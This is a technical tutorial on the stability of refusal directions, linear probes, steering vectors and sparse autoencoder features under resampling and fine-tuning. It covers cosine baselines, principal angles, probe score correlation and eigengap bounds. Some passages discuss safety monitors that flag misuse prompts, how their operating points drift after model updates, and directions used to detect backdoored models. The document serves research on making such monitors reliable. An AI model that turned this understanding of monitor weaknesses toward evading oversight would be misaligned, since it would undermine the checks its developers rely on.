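# How stable steering directions and linear probes are under resampling and fine-tuning

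## Directions, probes and sparse features in a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces a reply. Some properties of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers use such a direction to detect the property, as a monitor does, or to steer the model, which means shifting the numbers along the direction to change the model's behaviour. Researchers estimate the direction from a limited set of prompts on one version of one model. Other prompts, another random start or further training may give a different direction, although both uses treat it as fixed.

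### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs them through several dozen layers. Each layer computes an internal state for every token position (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). This state, called an activation, is a vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, with $d$ usually in the thousands. Attention lets the state at one position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model generates its next token from the state at the last position. The positions just after a request are therefore a natural place to look for information about the whole request.

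Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the activation at position $i$ that enters layer $l$ changes in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

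Here MLP is a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. If an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at some layer, later layers receive it as one more term in the sum, so steering doesn't require changing the model's weights.

A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues popularised the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The claim doesn't hold for every feature, since models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. It has plenty of support for some features, but success with one is no evidence about the next. Results can also depend heavily on how a feature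 is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers recovered black versus white stones from the activations with 62–75% accuracy, and "my stone" versus "your stone" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, feature definition and dataset. Any of these can change after a direction is published.

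### Estimating a direction

The simplest estimate is the mean difference, the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it:

$$r = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x \in D_+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x \in D_-} x .$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector, and "direction" will mean such a vector from here on. The running example is the refusal direction, the mean difference between prompts that a model refuses, or should refuse, and prompts that it answers. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each combination of layer and position after the instruction gives its own mean difference, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions would yield 160 candidates. They chose one by testing how each candidate affected refusal on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The refusal direction therefore depends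 on 320 prompts, with 256 used to compute the candidates and 64 used to choose among them.

Later work uses the same subtraction with different inputs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, and averages over either the template tokens after the user's message or the model's entire reasoning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each evaluation split. All of these directions share a name but are not necessarily the same vector.

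Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest spread in a set of points, offers another route. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied it to differences between paired activations, for instance from the same instruction with an honest and a dishonest prompt. Write $\delta_i = (-1)^i(a_i^+ - a_i^-)$ for the difference in pair $i$, with every other sign flipped, and $\bar\delta$ for the average. The leading component is

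$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \big(u^\top(\delta_i - \bar\delta)\big)^2 ,$$

or equivalently the eigenvector of the differences' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue. The flipping matters because the method measures spread around the average. Without it, centring would subtract the very shift that the pairs have in common. The maximisation cannot tell $v$ from $-v$, so a few labelled examples have to settle the sign. Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128 stimuli.

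A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from activations, a tool that dates from a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. It computes a score $w^\top x + b$. A logistic probe turns the score into a probability and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy between predicted and true labels. A discriminant probe has a closed formula, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write as

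$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of activations within each class, pooled over the two. The formula discounts directions along which examples of one class vary a lot anyway. Suppose two classes differ by one unit in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the within-class variance is 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The mean difference points along $(1, 1)$ and the discriminant probe along $(1, 1/9)$, about 39 degrees away. Neither is wrong. One describes how the classes differ and the other how best to tell them apart.

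With 256 prompts and thousands of dimensions, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix before inverting, and as $\lambda$ grows the result approaches the mean difference. The shortage of data also affects logistic probes. Many different vectors can separate the training prompts perfectly, and the penalty on large weights largely determines which one the fit returns.

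The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor also needs a threshold, and its false-positive and true-positive rates at that threshold are its operating point. If a model update added two units to every score, the AUROC would not change, but the monitor would flag far more traffic at the same threshold.

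### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods so far begin with a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins without one. It is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features, each with its own decoder vector. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z ,$$

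with a training loss of $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. The encoder matrix has $m$ rows and the decoder matrix $m$ columns, with $m$ much larger than $d$, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out.

Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its encoder row determines when the feature switches on, and its decoder column is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, uses the encoder row for detection and the decoder column for steering. To find a feature for a given concept, one of its variants scores every feature on labelled examples and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. Shuffling the features changes neither the reconstruction nor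 the loss, so their numbering is arbitrary, and feature 7 in one training run has no special relation to feature 7 in another.

### Fine-tuning and post-training

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It alters the weights, and so the same prompt afterwards produces different activations. A cheaper variant, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a low-rank correction:

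$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; r \ll \min(d,k).$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank $r = 16$ has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. The low rank limits how one matrix's output can change for a given input. The change in the residual stream can still span more than 16 dimensions, because developers usually adapt many matrices and the layers between them are nonlinear.

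Pretraining on large text collections produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, describes a typical sequence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then rewards the model for generating answers that pass a rule-based check, for example on a maths problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older alternative, uses rewards from a model trained to predict people's preferences.

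Studying the effect of each training stage requires the intermediate models, which many developers do not release. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a family of open models with checkpoints from every stage. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a similar series of base, SFT and fully post-trained models, and computed truthfulness and refusal directions for each by mean difference.

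### Same vector, same subspace, same function

A developer might compute a refusal direction once and keep using it as a monitor or a steering vector. A monitor uses the direction to score each incoming prompt and flags prompts that score above a threshold. This is close to current practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini, though the probes they favour are more complex than a single direction. They focused on cyberattack requests, which closely resemble ordinary questions about defending a system, so a small shift in scores can mean missed attacks or blocked customers. A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, as in $x \leftarrow x + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the direction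 no longer lines up with refusal, adding it may have too little effect or disturb something unrelated.

Whether the stored direction is "still the same" has at least three meanings.

Stability can mean that a new estimate of a vector points the same way as the old one, whatever its length and, for a principal component, whatever its sign. Even then, whether length and sign matter depends on the intended use. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that Arditi and colleagues use one array of numbers in two ways. They add it to activations at its original length, so its length matters, and they project it out of activations, where only the line through it matters.

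Stability can mean that different runs recover the same subspace, even if they return different axes for it. Some concepts need several directions, and an analysis may return any set of axes for the space they span. If one run gives the axes $e_1$ and $e_2$, and another gives $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, both pairs span the same plane, but each axis in one run lies 45 degrees from both axes in the other.

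Stability can also mean that a direction keeps the same function of the input, so that a probe gives the same scores on the same prompts, or a steering vector causes the same change in behaviour. Two probes $w$ and $w+u$ rank all prompts identically if $u^\top x$ takes the same value for every activation $x$ that occurs, however large $u$ is. Many vectors $u$ meet this condition on the 256 training prompts alone, because the activations for those prompts vary along at most 255 dimensions out of thousands. Very different probes can therefore agree on the training prompts, so agreement is informative only when it is measured on fresh prompts.

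A probe with fixed $w$ and $b$ computes the same function as long as the model is unchanged, but may compute a different one after the model is updated. Yao and colleagues work through the case where activations change by an invertible linear map and a shift, $x' = Ax + t$. A mean difference $r$ then becomes $Ar$, while a probe needs weights $A^{-\top}w$ and an adjusted bias to give the same scores as before. For example, if the update only doubles one coordinate, that coordinate of the mean difference doubles, while the matching probe weight must halve.

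### What can change

Several things can vary between one estimate and the next, and they affect the various objects differently.

- Another draw of prompts from the same source gives other averages and other fitted weights. The fixed point for comparison is the population direction, the one that unlimited data from that source would give.
- Prompt wording and format can change while the concept stays put. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven formats, which differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction came first and whether the prompt included worked examples.
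- The seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run, can change in probe training. A mean difference involves no such choices once the prompts are chosen. A logistic probe with a squared penalty has a single best solution, so its seed matters only if training stops short of it. Nonlinear probes can settle in different places, and Kramár and colleagues turn this to use by training many seeds and selecting among the results.
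- An SAE seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the data, and with them which features the network ends up learning.
- Fine-tuning changes the activations themselves. The developer can then keep the old direction or estimate a new one, and has to ask of each whether it does the old job. A new pretraining seed goes further and produces another model with its own coordinates, so that comparing raw vectors means little without a map between the two spaces.

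Serving conditions add a smaller amount of variation because batch size and numerical precision change how the hardware rounds. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) isolates this effect.

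## Choosing a measure of whether two directions agree

Two estimates of a refusal direction almost never match exactly. To judge whether they are close enough, a researcher needs a measure of their agreement and the value it would take if they were unrelated. Cosine similarity is the usual measure for single vectors, but subspaces require principal angles, and probes require a comparison of their scores.

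### Cosine and its chance level

The cosine between two unit-length directions $u$ and $v$ is $u^\top v$. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A principal component has no fixed sign, so the absolute value of the cosine is the sensible measure for comparing principal components.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. If we take $v$ as the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of $u$. The $d$ squared coordinates of $u$ add up to one, so each averages $1/d$. For random directions, the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 at $d = 4{,}096$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density, which is proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. This is very close to a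 normal curve, so over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of zero, or ±0.047 at this width.

Beating chance is a very low bar. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) covers three models in which the chance standard deviation of the cosine is between 0.014 and 0.018. Most of the steering vectors had split-half cosines of at least 0.91, but some image vectors for emotion and spatial concepts went as low as 0.45. A cosine of 0.45 is at least 25 standard deviations above chance, but it means the two halves of the data gave vectors 63 degrees apart.

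The $1/\sqrt{d}$ figure also assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but activations are not. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on bias tests for word vectors, explains that the dimensions with the most variance dominate the cosine, which makes vectors look more alike than they should and hides real differences along low-variance dimensions. For random directions drawn with covariance $\Sigma$, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. If 100 of 8,192 dimensions held all the variance in equal shares, this would be 0.1 instead of 0.011. The example is realistic, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its activations from a model of that width.

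Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters in *SteerCheck*. They computed a steering vector to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of examples, and compared it with three kinds of random directions, using 320 of each.

| How they drew the random directions | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector | Share of cosines at or above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
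| Uniformly over the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Inside the span of the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 8% |
| From the same pairs, swapping the two labels in each pair at random | 0.58 | 25% |

A cosine of 0.5 is thus 35 standard deviations from zero on the uniform baseline but quite ordinary on the shuffled-label baseline. The choice of baseline also affected conclusions about steering. The real vector changed behaviour more than every uniform direction, but less than four shuffled-label directions, all of which had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector.

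The reason lies in how the shuffled vector arises. Write $d_i$ for the difference within pair $i$ and $u$ for the direction of the average difference. Random signs make the shuffled sum zero on average, but they don't remove the part of each $d_i$ that lies along $u$. To a first approximation, Luo and colleagues show, the standard deviation of the cosine is

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)},$$

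where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more data does not shrink it. In the extreme case where every pair differs by exactly $u$, every shuffled vector is $u$ or $-u$ up to length. A wide shuffled-label baseline can therefore mean that the activations vary along only a few dimensions, or that the concept is very consistent across pairs, which is hardly a fault. It makes sense to report $A$ alongside the cosine.

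Directions for unrelated labels avoid this problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built 38 of them from the same prompts as a harmfulness direction, using labels such as whether the prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Comparing the harmfulness direction with these tests whether it behaves differently from any other mean difference on those prompts. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses shuffled labels and random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce an effect, and covariance-matched directions test whether any typical direction would.

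### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Suppose two runs each return $k$ directions. Stack them as the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$, with the columns in each matrix perpendicular and of length one. Comparing the matrices entry by entry is pointless because any rotation of the columns spans the same subspace. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, define the principal angles from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $U_1^\top U_2$:

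$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i, \qquad 0 \le \theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_k \le 90^\circ .$$

The first angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. When $k = 1$, $\theta_1$ is the ordinary angle between two lines.

A single summary is the overlap. Let $P_1 = U_1U_1^\top$ and $P_2 = U_2U_2^\top$ be the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. Then

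$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_1P_2)}{k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

which is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

For a small example, let one run return $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and let another return $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$. No vector from one run has an absolute cosine above 0.8 with a vector from the other, so a researcher who required 0.9 would report that nothing recurred. But

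$$U_1^\top U_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

is a rotation, both its singular values are 1, and the overlap is 1. Now tilt the last vector out of the plane, to $(-0.64, 0.48, 0.6)$. The singular values become 1 and 0.8, the angles 0 and 37 degrees, and the overlap $(1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82$.

Overlap is an average, so it can be high even when one subspace completely lacks a direction found in the other. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine dimensions and differ completely in the tenth, the overlap is 0.9 and the largest angle is 90 degrees. That difference matters a great deal if the tenth dimension carries refusal. The sine of the largest angle equals the spectral norm of $P_1 - P_2$, so it measures the worst case. For a particular direction $u$, the squared length of $P_2u$ gives the share of $u$ that the other run's subspace contains.

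Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space overlap by $k/d$ on average. This is tiny when $k$ is small, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees between random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions. But two random subspaces that each fill 60% of the space overlap by 0.6, so a high overlap between large subspaces needs to be compared with $k/d$ before it counts as agreement.

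### Correlation between two probes' scores

A linear probe affects a monitor only through its scores, so the natural functional comparison is whether two probes score the same prompts alike. If activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the scores $w_1^\top x$ and $w_2^\top x$ have covariance $w_1^\top\Sigma w_2$, and their correlation is

$$\rho(w_1,w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma w_1 \cdot w_2^\top\Sigma w_2}} .$$

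The correlation $\rho$ resembles a cosine in which each dimension is weighted by how much the activations vary along it. Take $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (1,4)$. The cosine is $1/\sqrt{17} = 0.24$, an angle of 76 degrees. The correlation has numerator 1 and denominator $\sqrt{1 \times (1 + 16 \times 0.01)} = \sqrt{1.16}$, so $\rho = 0.93$. The large second weight has little effect on $\rho$ because the activations vary little along the second coordinate.

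Cosine can also be high when the score correlation is low. With $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$ and $w_2 = (1, 0.2)$, the cosine with $w_1$ is 0.98 but the score correlation is only 0.45. So two probes with a cosine near 1 may flag different prompts.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues call this quantity Mahalanobis cosine similarity. They trained truthfulness probes on different datasets and tested each on the others. With $\Sigma$ from the test dataset, the Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and one trained on that dataset explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), found the same pattern for other models and for tasks unrelated to truth. On general language benchmarks, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 94% of the variance and the ordinary cosine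 6%.

They also explain why the relation is almost a straight line. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and the class means lie $s$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also balanced and the best possible probe separates them very widely, the correlation with that probe is about $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both flatten at similar rates as $s$ grows. At $s = 1$ the correlation is 0.45 and the AUROC 0.76, and at $s = 2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92. For those two correlations, the line $\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + 0.56 \times \text{correlation}$ gives 0.75 and 0.90.

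The theory requires a reference probe close to the best one. When the follow-up used a mean difference as the reference instead, the share of variance explained fell to 79%. The covariance must also be computed over all prompts together. With the covariance computed within classes, the share was 83%.

When all prompts are used together, the scores of two accurate probes will correlate simply because both track the label. If each probe separates the classes by $s$ standard deviations and their scores are unrelated within each class, the correlation is still $s^2/(4+s^2)$. At $s = 4$ that is 0.8, even though the probes' mistakes are unrelated. A developer who wants to know whether a new probe misses the same attacks as the old one should also compute the correlation among harmful prompts alone.

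The choice of prompts also matters, because $\Sigma$ is computed from a particular dataset, and two probes can agree on everyday traffic but disagree on cyberattack requests. Like the AUROC, the correlation doesn't detect a change in the scale or offset of a probe's scores, even if that change moves the monitor's operating point.

### Coordinates

Cosine depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose the activations have standard deviation 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The mean differences $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. Standardising the activations, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, turns these into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0.

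Real models have coordinates like this. In one model family that Tsatsos studied, the cosine between the harmfulness directions of a base model and its distilled successor, computed on raw activations, ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data. Tsatsos attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave a steady 0.82, so the direction had turned by about 35 degrees, though the old probe still worked. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers. It is important to put both vectors in the same units and to state which units were used.

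Probe weights also need a conversion, because many researchers standardise activations before fitting a logistic probe. Weights from probes with different scalers are then in different units. The equivalent weights for raw activations are $w_i/s_i$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $i$. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes this conversion before taking any cosine.

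Score correlation avoids this problem as long as $w$ and $\Sigma$ use the same coordinates, because the scores do not change. For mean differences, the matching measure replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma^{-1}$. Yao and colleagues showed that probe weights and mean differences transform in opposite ways when the activations change by a linear map, so they need opposite corrections. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the $\Sigma^{-1}$ version, estimating the covariance from 600 prompts and adding 0.001 times the identity matrix. Outside the few hundred dimensions that 600 prompts can cover, the added constant alone determines the weighting, so the result can depend heavily on it.

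Directions from a model and its fine-tune can be meaningfully compared directly, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so coordinate 7 of the residual stream begins with the same role in both. There is no reason to expect separately pretrained models to use the same axes, since rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the outputs essentially the same. Tsatsos cites a 2024 Anthropic study in which directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

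Comparing separately pretrained models therefore requires an alignment map. A researcher runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map $x' \approx Ax + t$ from one set of activations to the other, uses it to carry the direction across, and then takes a cosine. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the map can be too flexible, since a linear map can usually send every activation in one model exactly to its partner in the other, even if the pairing is random. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020), a statistics paper, describes a useful precaution for a related problem, fitting the matching on half of the data and measuring agreement on the other half. For probes, it is simpler to run each probe on the same prompts in its own model and correlate the two lists of scores, which requires no map.

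### Matching unordered sets of SAE features

Features in an SAE have no meaningful order, so a researcher comparing two SAEs must first decide which features correspond. One rule matches each feature in SAE A to the feature in SAE B with the highest decoder cosine similarity, even if several features in A get the same match. The alternative is to use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment that maximises the total cosine similarity over all matched pairs.

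Consider two features in each SAE, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Under the best-cosine rule, both A features are matched to B1, and both count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their total cosine (0.6 + 0.8) exceeds that of the alternative pairing (0.9 + 0.1). Only the pair A2 and B1 then passes the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, both rules count 100% of the A features as recurring.

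In practice the two rules usually agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used best cosine with a threshold of 0.7. Switching to the Hungarian assignment gave almost the same set of matched features, with the intersection 97.8% the size of the union. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one assignment on principle, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also found little difference.

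The other requirements for a match can matter far more. Paulo and Belrose run the assignment separately on encoder and decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compared a loose and a strict criterion on the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48% of features had a best decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared under the strict rule. The choice of denominator can also change the result. In another of their configurations, 12.5% of all features were shared, compared with 22.5% of those still alive, meaning features whose encoder and decoder vectors had not collapsed or drifted apart.

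The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. It corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees and is far above chance, since the best of 16,384 random candidates in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowered the share of features counted as stable for every type of SAE they tried, but did not change how the types ranked. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for consistency as a goal in SAE research, avoids the threshold by averaging similarity over all one-to-one pairs. However, the average can be the same whether half the features match perfectly and the rest not at all, or all of them match moderately well.

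A match in direction also leaves open whether two features switch on for the same inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore correlates the features' activations over a set of examples, a measure that *Semantic Convergence* (2025) also uses to match features between different language models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and activation in a single error for vision models. Subtracting a feature's contribution from the activations is an ablation, and the relative squared difference between the contributions of two matched features is

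$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between their activation strengths across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Li accepts an error of at most 0.25. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair at the customary cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same inputs. The usual threshold can show that two features are related, but it is too loose to show that one can replace the other.

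The table pairs each question with a measure and with what that measure leaves out.

| Question | Measure | Reference value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new estimate point the same way? | Cosine, or its absolute value if the sign is arbitrary | $1/\sqrt{d}$ for uniform random directions; larger for shuffled or unrelated labels | Whether the difference affects scores or behaviour |
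| Do two sets of directions span the same subspace? | Principal angles and overlap | Overlap of $k/d$ | Which axes each run chose; an average can hide one lost direction |
| Do two probes score prompts alike? | Score correlation on fresh prompts, overall and within each class | $s^2/(4+s^2)$ for accurate probes that share only the label | Changes of scale or threshold |
| Does a monitor still flag the right prompts? | False-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use | The rates before the update | Why the rates changed |
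| Do two steering vectors do the same thing? | Change in the model's outputs on the same prompts | The effect of control vectors at a matched strength | Whether the vectors are alike |
| Do separately pretrained models share a direction? | Cosine after an alignment map, on prompts not used to fit it | The same procedure with prompts paired at random | Agreement that only a nonlinear map would reveal |
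| How many SAE features recur? | Matched share, with the rule, threshold and denominator stated | The share for an SAE with random decoder vectors | Whether matched features are active on the same inputs, unless the rule tests it |

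## Using the eigengap to bound how far a subspace can turn

Principal angles measure how far a subspace has turned between two estimates. Perturbation theory can bound these angles in advance, using the size of the change in the underlying matrix and the gaps between its eigenvalues. These bounds apply to directions from an eigendecomposition or a singular value decomposition, such as the principal components that Zou and colleagues computed from paired activations. Mean differences and trained probes are not eigenvectors, so other formulas describe their sampling error.

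### Why nearly equal variances make directions unstable

Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated axes, with variances $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$. The leading principal component is then the first axis. Now suppose that a new set of prompts gives the same two variances but a small covariance $e$ between the axes:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 & e \\ e & \lambda_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

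A unit vector at an angle $\theta$ from the first axis now captures a variance of

$$\lambda_1 - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\sin^2\theta + e\,\sin 2\theta .$$

Turning away from the first axis loses variance in proportion to the eigengap, which is $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$ here, and gains some from $e$. If the gap is small, turning costs almost nothing, so even a small $e$ can move the maximum a long way. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact turn:

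$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

With eigenvalues of 1.0 and 0.9 and a perturbation of $e = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 1 and the leading eigenvector turns by 22.5 degrees. With eigenvalues of 1.0 and 0.5, the same perturbation turns it by only 5.7 degrees. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case with eigenvalues $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, where a perturbation of norm about $1.4\epsilon$ turns the leading eigenvector by 45 degrees, however small $\epsilon$ is. If the two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane captures the same variance, so there is no leading direction to recover.

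### The Davis–Kahan theorem and two variants

Let $\Sigma$ be a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, and let $\hat\Sigma = \Sigma + E$ be its perturbed version, with eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \hat\lambda_d$. The spectral norm $\|E\|$ is the most that the perturbation $E$ can stretch a unit vector. For the $k = s - r + 1$ eigenvalues numbered $r$ to $s$, let the columns of $V$ and $\hat V$ be the matching unit eigenvectors $v_j$ of $\Sigma$ and $\hat v_j$ of $\hat\Sigma$. The principal angles between the two column spaces are $\theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_k$. For the $k$ leading directions, $r = 1$ and $s = k$.

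The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 bounds the largest of these angles:

$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|E\|}{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \min\big(\hat\lambda_{r-1} - \lambda_r,\; \lambda_s - \hat\lambda_{s+1}\big) > 0,$$

with $\hat\lambda_0 = \infty$ and $\hat\lambda_{d+1} = -\infty$. The quantity $\delta$ is the distance from the chosen original eigenvalues to the nearest perturbed eigenvalue outside the chosen group.

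A short calculation for the leading eigenvector shows why $\delta$ is in the denominator. For any $j \ge 2$, the definition of an eigenvector gives

$$\hat v_j^\top E\, v_1 = \hat v_j^\top \hat\Sigma\, v_1 - \hat v_j^\top \Sigma\, v_1 = (\hat\lambda_j - \lambda_1)\,\hat v_j^\top v_1 .$$

Dividing by $\hat\lambda_j - \lambda_1$ gives the component of the old eigenvector along $\hat v_j$. The vectors $\hat v_2, \dots, \hat v_d$ span the space perpendicular to $\hat v_1$, so the squares of these components add up to $\sin^2\theta$. Every denominator is at least $\delta$ in absolute value, and the squared numerators add up to at most $\|Ev_1\|^2$. Therefore $\sin\theta \le \|Ev_1\|/\delta \le \|E\|/\delta$. Chen and colleagues prove the version for whole subspaces in the same way.

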